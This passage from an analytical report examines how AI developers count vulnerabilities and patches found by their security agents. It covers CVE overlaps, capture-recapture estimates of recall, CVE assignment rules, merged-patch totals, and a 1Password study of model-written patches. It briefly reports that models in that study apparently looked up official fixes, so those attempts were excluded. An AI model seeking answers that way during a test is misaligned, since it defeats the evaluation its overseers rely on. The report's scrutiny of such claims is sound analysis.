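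OpenAI's overlap is harder to assess. Its March 2026 announcement refers to fourteen CVEs "with dual reporting on two", but doesn't identify the two or the other finder. The appendix lists 16 CVEs, including two in OpenSSL that AISLE also claims. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026), AISLE's account of an earlier release, says AISLE discovered all twelve flaws in it. It names a researcher from another company, Metadust, as a later co-reporter of one, CVE-2025-11187, and doesn't mention OpenAI in that passage. The two OpenSSL flaws in OpenAI's appendix are the most likely pair, but only OpenAI or the OpenSSL project could confirm that. OpenAI was right to disclose the overlap, but "dual reporting" only supports a claim that OpenAI reported the two flaws, not that it reported them first.

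The six dnsmasq flaws had even more finders. CERT/CC's *dnsmasq contains several vulnerabilities* (2026), the official notice, credits five people and mentions neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Four of the five found the same flaw, CVE-2026-2291. Zero Day Initiative's *dnsmasq DNS Response Heap-based Buffer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) records another report of that flaw, dated 31 March, though the person who made it could be one of the four. CERT/CC locates the flaw in a function that extracts names, while the Zero Day Initiative locates it in the handling of one type of DNS record, so without the shared CVE number a reader could easily mistake it for two flaws.

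SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) reported that Codex had flagged patterns matching four of the six dnsmasq flaws, which only later received CVEs and fixes. This is some evidence that Codex can find flaws that matter to other people. But a "pattern" could be the exact mistake or only a suspicious piece of code, and the article doesn't say how many other patterns Codex flagged in dnsmasq. It also gives no date for Codex's work, so it doesn't show that Codex found the flaws first. Treated as a small recall test, the result is 67%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 30% to 90%. OpenAI would also have had less reason to publicise a score of zero out of six.

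Anthropic claims two of the six as well. One of them, CVE-2026-4892, lets an attacker on the local network overflow a block of memory with an overlong identifier. Anthropic logged the finding on 8 April and sent it to the maintainer through Trail of Bits on 7 May. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4892 dnsmasq* (2026) shows that the company had recorded the flaw by 14 April, with the same file and line number that Anthropic gives. Claude may have found the flaw before Red Hat knew about it, but somebody else probably told the people responsible for fixing it.

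Anthropic's hash commitment can't settle who found the flaw first. The company's records date the commitment to 7 May, but according to Garrity, it put its ledger online on 22 May. The flaw was already public by then. A commitment can prove an early discovery only if the developer publishes it soon after finding the flaw.

### What overlaps reveal about recall

Duplicate findings make it harder to add up developers' totals, but they can also be used to estimate recall on real code, where nobody has a complete list of the flaws. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch more and see how many have marks.

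Suppose agents A and B search the same program. A finds 40 flaws, B finds 30, and 12 of these are the same. A has found 12 of B's 30 flaws, or 40%. If B's flaws are typical of all the flaws in the program, A has found about 40% of those too. Its 40 flaws are then 40% of the total, which gives

total flaws ≈ (A's flaws × B's flaws) / shared flaws = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

B's recall is about 30%. Together the agents have found 58 flaws, so about 42 remain.

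The estimate is rough. The Wilson interval for 12 out of 30 is 25% to 58%, so the program could plausibly contain between about 70 and 160 flaws.

More seriously, the formula assumes the two searches are independent. If B is more likely to find a flaw that A has found, the agents share more flaws than they would in independent searches, and the formula overstates their recall. Suppose the program has 10 easy flaws, which both agents always find, and 300 hard ones, of which A finds 30 and B finds 20. If their searches for the hard flaws are independent, they should share about 30 × 20 / 300 = 2 of them. The published numbers would again be 40, 30 and 12, and the formula would again give a total of 100 flaws. The true total is 310, so A's recall is 13% rather than the 40% the formula gives.

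This is a realistic worry for vulnerability-hunting agents, because their models were probably trained on much of the same code and many of the same advisories. The formula can instead understate the agents' recall if one concentrates on memory errors and the other on faulty permission checks, because they will then find few of the same flaws.

Developers could reduce both errors by publishing overlaps for each type of flaw. In the example, separate estimates for the easy and hard flaws would give 10 and 300, which add up to the correct total. Nobody knows in advance which flaws are easy, but the type of flaw, its age and the part of the program it affects could help predict this.

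The dnsmasq credits show why a handful of flaws isn't enough to estimate the total reliably. CERT/CC credits Hugo Martinez with two flaws and Royce M with five, with one in common. The formula gives an estimate of 2 × 5 / 1 = 10 flaws. If they had shared both of Martinez's flaws, the estimate would have been 5, fewer than the six already known. The credits also leave out any flaws that never received a CVE.

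For better estimates, developers would need to scan the same version of the same projects and agree on a rule for matching reports. If a stricter rule matched only 8 of the 12 shared flaws, the estimated total would rise from 100 to 150 and A's recall would drop to 27%.

For fixed flaws, developers could publish the commit with the fix and the date their agent found the problem. For unfixed ones, a body such as CERT/CC could compare the lists privately and publish only the three numbers. Comparing hash commitments wouldn't work, because developers would describe the same flaw in different words and so produce different hashes. Trail of Bits may already know about some overlaps, since it handles findings from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes, though its agreements with the two companies might stop it from sharing them.

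Overlaps would also help maintainers decide how long to keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. Kelley reasoned that if well-meaning researchers had found the dnsmasq flaws so many times, attackers must have been able to find them too, so keeping them secret for long had little point. He planned to fix most bugs in public as quickly as possible and to release each new version with as few bugs as he could.

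## What a count of CVEs shows

The dnsmasq reports could be matched because several of them shared a CVE number. CVE numbers give everyone the same name for a vulnerability, but AI developers also cite how many they have as a measure of performance. OpenAI cited fourteen in its March 2026 announcement, and Anthropic's dashboard showed 230 by November. A CVE count is harder to inflate than a developer's own count of findings because outside bodies usually assign the CVEs, although those bodies don't all count in the same way.

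### How a vulnerability gets a CVE

Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign a CVE. According to runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), there are nearly 500 CNAs, including software companies, open-source projects, research groups and firms that run bug bounties. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the first chance to assign one to the CNA whose remit fits best, often the software's maker. If a vulnerability is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether the vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root has another CNA assign the number.

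A CNA should assign a CVE if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the vulnerability is or will be public, and the software falls within its remit. It doesn't need a working exploit, and there is no minimum severity. If a CNA can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign a CVE anyway, so that people have a name for the problem.

Under the rules, two flaws should get separate CVEs if developers could fix either one without fixing the other, but a CNA that isn't sure should assign only one. Products that contain the same faulty code share a CVE, however many findings an AI developer counts for it.

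Most of these rules say "should", which the document defines as a recommendation, so CNAs have a lot of discretion.

Anyone can dispute a CNA's decision. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, the complaint goes first to the CNA and can then move up through the Roots. A CNA can withdraw a CVE by rejecting it, for instance because it duplicates another or no vulnerability exists. If the two sides can't agree, the record can stay public with a "disputed" tag.

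CNAs rarely withdraw a CVE once it is public. In the runZero article, Tod Beardsley, who sits on the CVE Program's board, counted 40,480 records for 2025. CNAs had rejected 1,648 of them, but only 85 after publication, or about 0.2% of all records. Another 120 were tagged as disputed. Beardsley suggests that most CVEs may be sound, but also that disputing one may be so much trouble that few people bother. The low rejection rate therefore isn't strong evidence that the CVEs on a developer's list are correct.

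### What an identifier establishes

A published CVE shows that an authorised body, called a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), accepted an issue as a distinct vulnerability. This is useful outside evidence for an AI developer's claim, especially when the CNA also maintains the software, since it knows the code and has little reason to favour whoever found the flaw. But research groups can also become CNAs, and can assign CVEs to flaws they discovered themselves if no other CNA covers the product. The public record names the CNA, so readers can check whether it was independent of the finder.

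A CVE number alone doesn't show how severe a flaw is or whether an attacker could exploit it in practice, although many CVE records include a severity score. A count of CVEs also leaves out failed reports, such as the 40 from OSS Scanner that curl's maintainers didn't accept as vulnerabilities.

A CVE also doesn't show how much people helped the agent. CNAs can credit people, organisations or tools, in whatever wording they choose. VulnCheck collected some examples in April 2026. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in FreeBSD, fully autonomously. The record credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", which would also fit a researcher who did most of the work and asked Claude a few questions. For a flaw in wolfSSL, the credit is "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic", with no mention of Claude. In a May advisory, Mozilla (2026) credits a Firefox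 flaw to "OpenAI Preparedness, Bill Demirkapi", which doesn't show whether an agent was involved.

Many records have no credits at all. Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, examined all 4,889 CVE records published in a two-week window and found credits in 46.9% of them. The share depended heavily on who had assigned the CVE:

| CNA | Records with credits | All records |
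| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | 0 | 570 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 438 |
| Linux kernel | 0 | 416 |
| Red Hat | 82 | 143 |
| VulnCheck | 434 | 473 |
| WPScan | 342 | 342 |

GitHub collects credits and displays them on its own advisory pages, but it leaves them out of the CVE records. A search of the records for "Claude" or "OpenAI" would miss every flaw that GitHub, Microsoft or the Linux kernel team numbered in those two weeks. This matters a lot for AI developers because their agents mostly report flaws in open-source projects, many of which use GitHub.

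### OpenAI's fourteen CVEs

The appendix to OpenAI's announcement lists sixteen CVEs, two more than the fourteen in the main text. The simplest explanation is that the fourteen excludes the two flaws that also had another reporter. But the fourteen could also include them, in which case OpenAI miscounted somewhere. The difference is small, but readers can't resolve it from the announcement.

The sixteen CVEs come from only five projects:

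| Project | What it does | CVEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thorium | Analyses malware | 7 |
| GnuTLS | Encrypts connections | 3 |
| GOGS | Hosts code repositories | 2 |
| GnuPG | Encrypts and signs files and messages | 2 |
| OpenSSL | Encrypts connections | 2 |

Thorium belongs to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. A CISA advisory (2025) confirms that all seven CVEs, CVE-2025-35430 to CVE-2025-35436, are in Thorium, and credits "OpenAI Security Research" with each. The flaws are clearly different. One involves a division by zero, and another lets people keep using old login tokens after a password reset. So OpenAI didn't pad the list by splitting up one mistake. But the agent would have shown more range if it had found the flaws in seven different programs.

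One entry in OpenAI's appendix has two CVEs, both concerning the function that resends account verification emails. Thorium put no limit on how many emails someone could request, and a crafted email address could crash Thorium. CISA fixed the first problem by adding a time limit and the second in a separate change two weeks later. These are two vulnerabilities under the CVE Program's rules because developers could fix each without the other. OpenAI's fifteen entries and sixteen CVEs are therefore both reasonable counts of the same work.

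OpenAI's announcement lists Thorium among the projects to which the company reported "critical vulnerabilities", and the heading of its appendix describes the listed vulnerabilities as high-impact. CISA rated all seven Thorium CVEs medium, with scores between 4.2 and 5.4 out of 10. OpenAI may have meant "critical" to refer to the other projects, but the description doesn't fit the Thorium CVEs, which make up almost half the list.

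These records don't establish that an agent found the flaws, either. CISA's record for the division by zero gives the credit as ", OpenAI Security Research". The stray comma suggests that somebody left a person's name blank. The record doesn't mention Aardvark, which OpenAI announced a month after CISA published the advisory, so readers have to take OpenAI's word for the agent's part in the discovery. That requires less trust than accepting a total without a list of the flaws it counts, since the flaws and OpenAI's involvement in finding them are both on public record.

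CVE records can also contain errors about the flaws themselves. OpenAI describes CVE-2025-35430 as a flaw that lets an attacker write files to places they shouldn't be able to. The summary of CISA's advisory refers to reading files instead. CISA's own severity score for the flaw includes harm to the accuracy of data but not to its secrecy, which fits OpenAI's description better.

### Anthropic's 733 identifiers

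Most of the 230 CVEs and 503 GHSAs in Anthropic's total aren't public yet, because maintainers still have time to prepare a fix or nobody has published the record. The public lists contain 95 CVEs and 63 GHSAs, which is enough to see how much the two overlap.

Those 158 identifiers belong to only 98 findings. Of the 63 GHSAs, 56 are for findings that also have a public CVE. Four findings have two CVEs each, including the FreeBSD one, ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9. Three FreeRDP findings together have four CVEs and three GHSAs, and Anthropic lists all three GHSAs under each finding. Adding up these identifiers would give seven flaws, though there are probably three or four.

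If no finding had more than one identifier of each kind, the 733 identifiers in the full total would belong to between 503 and 733 findings, depending on how many findings have both a CVE and a GHSA. The public lists can't narrow this range much. In those lists, 89% of GHSAs have a matching CVE, but the share is probably lower overall, since Anthropic counts more than twice as many GHSAs as CVEs. Many of the unpublished GHSAs may be drafts for flaws that don't have a CVE yet. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing the number of findings with at least one identifier.

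### Flaws that never get their own CVE

A count of CVEs can also be much too low. A May 2026 SecurityWeek article, *Anthropic*, quoted the AI company as saying that it relies on Claude to scan for fixes that maintainers make without an advisory, and that it probably misses some.

Other vulnerabilities don't qualify for a CVE because, under the CVE Program's rules, CNAs shouldn't assign one to a flaw in software that was never available to the public. This excludes most flaws in a company's private code, however serious, probably including many of the 792 critical findings from OpenAI's beta. It also excludes flaws caught before release, such as the 20 or more that Google's agents stopped from reaching Chrome users in May. An agent that checks every change before release could therefore prevent a lot of harm without adding to the count of CVEs.

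Some vendors also put many bugs under one CVE, as Mozilla does with Firefox. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reported that the release's official advisory listed just over 40 CVEs, only three of them credited to Claude.

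The rest may have been grouped together. FreeBSD's *Mozilla -- Memory safety bugs* (2026), an entry in the project's list of security problems, covers Firefox 150 and links to dozens of separate bug numbers under a single heading. Mozilla has long grouped memory errors this way. The CVE Program recommends, but does not require, a separate number for each flaw that developers can fix independently.

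SecurityWeek took the small number of CVEs as a sign that many of the 271 were less severe or hard to exploit. Some may be, but the count doesn't show that, because a serious flaw in a group of fifty has no CVE of its own either. Mozilla's earlier work with Anthropic shows that this inference is unreliable. Mozilla said that Claude Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148, and VulnCheck lists exactly 22 Firefox CVEs from that February that credit Anthropic researchers using Claude.

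| Firefox version | Model | Vulnerabilities, by Mozilla's count | CVEs that credit Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 148 (February 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 22 |
| 150 (April 2026) | Early Claude Mythos Preview | 271 | 3 |

By Mozilla's count, the newer model, Mythos, found twelve times as many flaws as the older one, but it was credited with only about a seventh as many CVEs. One possible reason is that Mozilla's own team ran Mythos on Firefox, and a vendor has less need to write a separate public record for a bug it found itself than for one an outsider reported.

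The total of 271 bugs still comes from the vendor, Mozilla, which was working with Anthropic when it announced the number. But Mozilla had to fix these bugs, so it had a practical reason to reject false reports. Outsiders will also be able to check the linked bug reports once Mozilla makes them public.

The Linux kernel team, by contrast, assigns a CVE to nearly any bug fix that might matter for security, because a mistake in the kernel can often affect security in ways that nobody notices at the time. In Syed's two weeks it published 416 CVEs, or about 30 a day. An agent that found 50 memory errors in Linux might therefore receive 50 CVEs, while one that found 50 similar errors in Firefox might share a single CVE with Mozilla's own engineers. If the 400 kernel vulnerabilities that OpenAI credits to GPT-5.6-Cyber are in Linux, they could eventually produce hundreds of CVEs, about as many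 as the kernel team typically publishes in two weeks.

### VulnCheck's count

VulnCheck's tracking of Anthropic is the most persistent outside attempt to count an AI developer's CVEs. It began in April 2026, about a week after Project Glasswing launched, when Anthropic had not published a full list of its CVEs. VulnCheck searched every CVE record for the word "Anthropic" and found 75 results. It excluded 35 that described flaws in Anthropic's own tools, such as Claude Code, or in other companies' integrations with them. The other 40 credited Anthropic or its collaborators, and 28 of those were in Firefox.

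Only one of the 40 CVEs was explicitly linked to Glasswing. That was weak evidence about the programme, because it had launched so recently and Anthropic's policy gives maintainers 90 days to prepare a fix. VulnCheck acknowledged that more would come out later and that credits are incomplete. It also made a small mistake, attributing ten of the CVEs to the security firm Calif but crediting it with only nine in its list.

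By November, VulnCheck had improved its method by combining CVE records, GitHub security advisories (GHSAs), changes to the Linux kernel and Anthropic's own ledger, then searching advisories by hand for CVEs it had missed. This partly avoids the problem of blank credits, particularly for Linux and GitHub. VulnCheck had found 442 CVEs, nearly twice the 230 on Anthropic's dashboard.

Each count includes CVEs that the other lacks. VulnCheck's April list includes the 28 Firefox CVEs, none of which is in Anthropic's public list, which seems to cover a separate reporting programme. Anthropic's 230 include CVEs that aren't public yet, so VulnCheck can't count them. VulnCheck compares its 442 with the 217 ledger entries marked as fixed and concludes that it has tracked more than twice as many vulnerabilities as Anthropic has disclosed. But this compares CVEs with fixes, and Anthropic had already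 disclosed far more than 217 findings to maintainers.

VulnCheck also calculates that the 442 are about 0.5% of the 93,450 CVEs published so far in 2026. The arithmetic is right, and it usefully counters any suggestion that one company's models account for most of the vulnerabilities now being found. But the percentage isn't a good measure of how well the models search. Microsoft and the Linux kernel team each published 8% to 9% of the CVEs in Syed's sample. Microsoft's products are mostly outside Anthropic's open-source programme, and the kernel team's liberal policy on assigning CVEs makes the total larger.

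The share also depends on how vendors group bugs into CVEs. If Mozilla had given each of the 271 flaws its own CVE, the total would have been about 710 and the share nearly 0.8%, even though Claude would have found the same flaws. This assumes that VulnCheck's total includes only the three Mozilla CVEs that credit Claude.

### Whether attackers used the flaws

VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited two of the 442 vulnerabilities, or 0.45%. One of them, CVE-2026-26980, lets someone without an account read anything in the database of a site that runs Ghost, a program for publishing websites. Claude had rated this vulnerability critical. VulnCheck argues that the low rate undermines the claim that Mythos-class models have made vulnerability discovery much more dangerous.

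This argument is weak because people report vulnerabilities so that developers can fix them before attackers use them. The number exploited would be zero if the programme worked perfectly, but also if all 442 flaws were harmless.

Suppose one agent finds 100 flaws, ten of which attackers would have exploited if nobody had fixed them. The fixes prevent nine of those attacks, but attackers still exploit the tenth flaw on computers whose owners haven't installed the fix. A second agent also finds 100 flaws, but attackers would have exploited only one of them, and they exploit it despite the fix. Both agents have an exploitation rate of 1%, but only the first prevented any attacks.

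The timing of each attack would help tell these cases apart. If attackers were already using the Ghost flaw before Anthropic reported it, then Claude found something dangerous and the fix probably stopped some attacks. If they started afterwards, the advisory or the patch may have shown them where to look. VulnCheck's November article doesn't give the dates. The figure could also rise, because many of the CVEs are only a few months old and attackers sometimes return to old flaws in software that hasn't been updated, and it includes only attacks that somebody noticed.

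VulnCheck's scepticism is still partly justified. Attackers never use most vulnerabilities, whoever finds them, so Anthropic can't treat each CVE as an attack prevented. Attackers could exploit many of the flaws on its public list only under unusual conditions, such as after persuading somebody to open a malformed document in LibreOffice. Anthropic launched Glasswing with a warning about thousands of severe vulnerabilities, so it ought to show that at least some of them would have been useful to attackers. Google had more direct evidence of usefulness for the SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about.

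A fairer test would compare the 442 vulnerabilities with others of similar severity and age that other people found in the same projects. If attackers exploited 2% of those, Anthropic's 0.45% would suggest that the flaws Claude found were less useful to attackers, or that maintainers fixed them sooner. If attackers exploited about 0.5%, the low figure would not distinguish Claude's findings from other people's. The sample is just large enough for a rough comparison, since the 95% Wilson interval for two out of 442 runs from 0.1% to 1.6%.

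Even then, the comparison would leave out some of the most valuable security work. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes attacks that escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with shared objects in its code. Instead of fixing these flaws one at a time, Mozilla froze the objects by default. When its engineers later read the logs from their AI bug-hunting system, they saw many attempts to escape the same way, all of which the change had blocked. Mozilla found seeing this more rewarding than fixing more bugs, but blocked attempts don't get CVEs.

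## What a count of merged patches shows

A vulnerability can have a CVE number and still be open to attack, because the number only identifies it, whereas a patch changes the software. OpenAI acknowledged in June 2026 that vulnerability reports don't protect anyone on their own, and all three developers now publish counts of fixes.

### From proposal to installation

A patch usually begins as a pull request, which is a proposal to change a project's code. If the maintainers accept it, they merge the change into the code and then release a new version that contains it. Most users get the fix only when they install that version, so a router whose owner never updates it remains vulnerable.

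The developers count patches at different stages, and the patches have different authors:

| Count | Stage | Who wrote the patches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeMender, 72 | Merged | The agent, with human review |
| Patch the Planet, 472 | Merged | Engineers using OpenAI's models, and some maintainers |
| Anthropic, 629 | Released | Not stated |
| OpenAI, over 70,000 | A person marked the finding as fixed | Not stated |
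| OpenAI, over 500,000 | Software judged the finding to be fixed | Not stated |

Anthropic defines its count in two slightly different ways. The dashboard's definition requires maintainers to have created and released a fix, while the glossary's requires only that a patch has "landed" since the report, which could include a fix that nobody has released yet. None of the developers counts installed patches, which would be hard because open-source projects often don't know who runs their software.

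### What a merge adds to a report

Anyone can send a report, but a patch needs a maintainer's approval before it is merged. Maintainers know the code and have to look after the change for years, so they have little reason to accept a useless patch. A merged patch is therefore better evidence of useful work than a report, and outsiders can often read the change in the project's public history.

Maintainers also merge changes that have nothing to do with vulnerabilities. curl's maintainers, for instance, classed 36 of OSS Scanner's findings as ordinary bugs and quickly fixed most of them. A count of patched findings could include all of these fixes.

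A merged patch may also fail to remove the flaw. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a test of coding agents on 63 crashes from the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The Georgia Tech researchers read all 630 patches by hand and found 145 that compiled, passed the project's tests and stopped the crash, but were still wrong. Some enlarged a block of memory instead of correcting the miscalculation that made the program overflow it. Others changed how the program normally behaved. A maintainer who relied on the same automatic checks would have had no reason to reject any of the 145.

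### Patch the Planet's first week

Trail of Bits' account of the first week of Patch the Planet shows what a total of merged patches can include. Its engineers opened 64 pull requests across 19 projects, and maintainers had merged 37 of them by the end of the week. For python.org, the engineers added an automatic security check of the site's build scripts and fixed the problems it flagged. For PyPI, which distributes Python packages, they clarified a confirmation message for administrators. Trail of Bits says that its best contributions were arguably not bug or security fixes. Such work may be a good way to help a project, but the 37 merges didn't remove 37 vulnerabilities. The public total also leaves out work that went through private channels.

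Trail of Bits (2026) published a list of the pull requests, so anyone can look them up. The list includes eight fixes for aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, that aiohttp's maintainers wrote after Trail of Bits privately reported the flaws. The maintainers merged all eight within hours, which suggests they took the reports seriously but isn't evidence that OpenAI's models can write good patches. If the total of 37 includes these eight, they make up more than a fifth of it.

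The list divides the 64 pull requests into 37 merged and 27 open, with no category for those that maintainers refused. Perhaps nobody had refused one after only a week, or perhaps Trail of Bits left the refusals out. The programme's later total doesn't list refusals separately either. Maintainers have merged 472 of the 679 patches written, and the other 207 could be waiting for review or could have been refused.

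The merges also reflect a lot of human work. OpenAI acknowledges that its models produce many false positives, which Trail of Bits engineers have to remove by hand. In October 2026 OpenAI described a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The security firm Calif found the flaw with GPT‑5.6 Sol, and PHP's maintainers led the work on the fix. A count of patches wouldn't distinguish this fix from one that a model wrote by itself.

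### CodeMender's 72 fixes

It is clearer who wrote the patches in CodeMender's count. Popa and Flynn attribute them to the agent, although human researchers reviewed each one before Google submitted it. They say that projects have accepted "many" of the patches but don't say how many Google submitted. The acceptance rate would be 90% if Google submitted 80 patches, but only 24% if it submitted 300.

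Some of CodeMender's work is preventive and doesn't fix a specific flaw. In libwebp, a library for compressing images, the agent added annotations that make the compiler insert checks on the size of memory blocks. If the code tries to write past the end of a block, the check stops an attacker from using the mistake to run their own code. Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made it impossible to exploit a flaw that attackers used against iPhones in 2023.

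They don't make clear whether the 72 fixes include changes like these. If so, the total could overstate or understate the number of flaws addressed, because one annotation might protect code that was already safe and another might block several flaws that nobody has found. The number of patches also depends on how the engineers divide the work, since they could submit annotations for thirty functions as one patch or as thirty.

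Google's count of 72 patches dates from October 2025 and still appears to be its latest total. Google's announcements don't list the patches, so outsiders can't easily check them one by one.

Kilian and Ingram, who announced that CodeMender now patches flaws from OSS-Fuzz, describe two practices that would affect any future acceptance rate. Google doesn't send patches to projects that restrict AI-written code, and during the beta its engineers review every proposed patch. Maintainers will probably welcome both practices, but the patches they receive will be better than the agent's unfiltered output, and their projects will be more open to AI-written code than most. OSS-Fuzz would still be a good place to measure CodeMender's success, because each flaw comes with a crash that Google can reproduce. Google could publish how many patches it attached to reports, and how many of those the maintainers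 merged unchanged, rewrote or refused.

### OpenAI's half a million fixed findings

OpenAI's totals are far larger than Google's. By June 2026, people had marked more than 70,000 of Codex Security's findings as fixed, and the system had automatically determined that over 500,000 were fixed. A graphic in OpenAI's announcement shows the larger number as "500K+ Fixed findings", without the word "automatically".

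OpenAI doesn't publish the rule for the automatic count. The simplest rule would be to scan the code again and treat a finding as fixed if the agent no longer reports it. But these agents' output varies between runs. If an agent reports an unfixed flaw again 90% of the time, a second scan of 100,000 unfixed flaws would wrongly count about 10,000 as fixed. False positives that the agent didn't repeat would also be counted as fixed. A better rule would require the system to rerun the input that triggered the flaw. OpenAI may well do this, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement.

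Many of the half a million fixed findings were probably not severe. In the March figures, the agent reported 11,353 critical and high-severity findings in about 1.2 million commits. At that rate, the 30 million commits scanned by June would produce about 284,000. Even if customers had fixed all of those, more than 200,000 of the fixed findings would have been less severe. This estimate is rough because the rate may have changed after the beta.

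The figure of 70,000 is better evidence, since a person marked each finding as fixed. It would be more useful if OpenAI also published how many findings people dismissed. Dismissing 20,000 as false positives would be a good result, but dismissing two million would mean that most of the agent's reports had wasted people's time.

### 629 fixes or 217

Critics dispute how many of Anthropic's findings have been fixed. The company's dashboard listed 629 patched findings on 2 November 2026. VulnCheck found only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and called the results "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeated the lower number and noted that Anthropic hadn't responded to a request for comment.

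Both numbers come from Anthropic's website. They probably differ because Anthropic adds details to the ledger in stages. Once Anthropic has sent a report, the ledger shows the finding's status and severity ratings, but it doesn't name the project until the disclosure window closes. If a maintainer releases a fix before then, the dashboard can count it while the ledger entry is still marked only "disclosed". Anthropic doesn't confirm this, but the ledger's totals support it. According to Poireault, the ledger listed 4,866 findings as reported and 217 as fixed. These add up to 5,083, four fewer than the 5,087 reported findings on the dashboard. So the two pages almost certainly cover the same reports, and the 412 fixes missing from the ledger are probably among the 4,866 entries it lists only as reported.

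The two counts have differed since Anthropic launched the ledger in May. Anthropic's dashboard then showed 97 patched findings, while VulnCheck saw 27 in the ledger. By September, Garrity found 421 on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger.

| 2026 | Patched, on the dashboard | Fixed, in the ledger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | 97 | 27 |
| September | 421 | 202 |
| November | 629 | 217 |

The ledger shows only 15 more fixes in two months, and VulnCheck uses this to argue that fixing had almost stopped. The dashboard's total rose by 208 over the same period. If the dashboard is right, the ledger's increase of 15 mostly reflects how slowly Anthropic reveals fixes, rather than how slowly maintainers make them.

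A short delay doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. That policy covers reports sent from January 2027, and older reports follow earlier rules with a 90-day deadline. By November, all 421 fixes from the September dashboard were about two months old, so if a 30-day wait were the only cause, the ledger should have shown at least 421 fixes, not 217. Waiting the full 90 days even after an early fix would explain more of the difference. Garrity also noticed that Anthropic updates the ledger infrequently, in batches.

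Anthropic could clear this up by marking an entry as patched as soon as the fix is out, which it could do without naming the project.

### Slow fixes and rejected reports

The choice of denominator makes even more difference than the choice between 629 and 217:

| Divided by | 629 patched | 217 marked fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,087 reported findings | 12.4% | 4.3% |
| 7,349 ledger entries | 8.6% | 3.0% |
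| 37,966 candidates | 1.7% | 0.6% |

The 4,866 reported findings are 92% of the 5,276 valid entries in the ledger and 13% of all candidates. Poireault mixes up the two percentages, writing that the reported findings are almost 13% of the valid entries.

Candidates are a poor denominator for judging fixes, because maintainers can't respond to findings that Anthropic hasn't sent them. Even if they had fixed every finding they received, the fixes would cover only 13% of candidates. The 1.7% therefore mostly measures how far Anthropic has got through its queue. The 12.4% is a fairer measure of what happened to the reports, but it still doesn't distinguish slow fixes from refusals.

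Slow fixes are weak evidence about the agent. A maintainer may agree that a flaw is real but have no time to fix it, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down for this reason. Between May and November, the dashboard's count of patched findings rose by about three a day, while reported findings more than tripled. Many of the newer reports were probably only weeks old in November.

A rejection is more informative, because it means someone who knows the code has looked at the report and disagreed with it. In VulnCheck's early tally of the OSS Scanner reports on curl, 34 reports were public, and the maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six and not yet assessed nine. Those nine were not yet evidence for or against the scanner. After assessing all 45 reports, the maintainers had accepted only five as vulnerabilities.

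Anthropic's dashboard doesn't show how many reports maintainers rejected. Maintainers had replied to at least 3,006 reports without releasing a fix, but a reply could have been "we'll fix this next month" or "this isn't a bug". Anthropic could separate the two by grouping reports by the month it sent them and publishing how many in each group maintainers had since fixed, refused or left open. Readers could then compare reports of the same age, and new reports wouldn't pull down the percentage fixed.

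The 629 also doesn't measure how well Claude writes patches. Anthropic suggests a patch in some of its reports but doesn't publish how many of those patches maintainers used. A few fixes may not have resulted from Anthropic's reports if someone else had reported the same flaw, as happened with dnsmasq.

### The FLAWED study

*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports how well models wrote security patches in a test by the password-manager company 1Password. The test used six serious vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI. All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Each official fix had to involve several files, functions or routes through the code, which ruled out simple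 cases.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5, both with access settings for security work. The models had a single attempt in some runs, could check a patch and try again in others, and could explore freely in the rest. The prompts came in nine kinds, some of which deliberately gave the wrong cause or suggested the wrong fix. Each model made 20 attempts with every combination of setup and prompt, which gave 3 × 9 × 20 = 540 patches per model for each vulnerability and 6,480 altogether. The researchers then excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the official fix.

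A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* give the results:

| Result | Share of patches |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed the flaw and nothing else changed | 26.0% |
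| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw at least partly open | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw open and added a new one | 2.2% |

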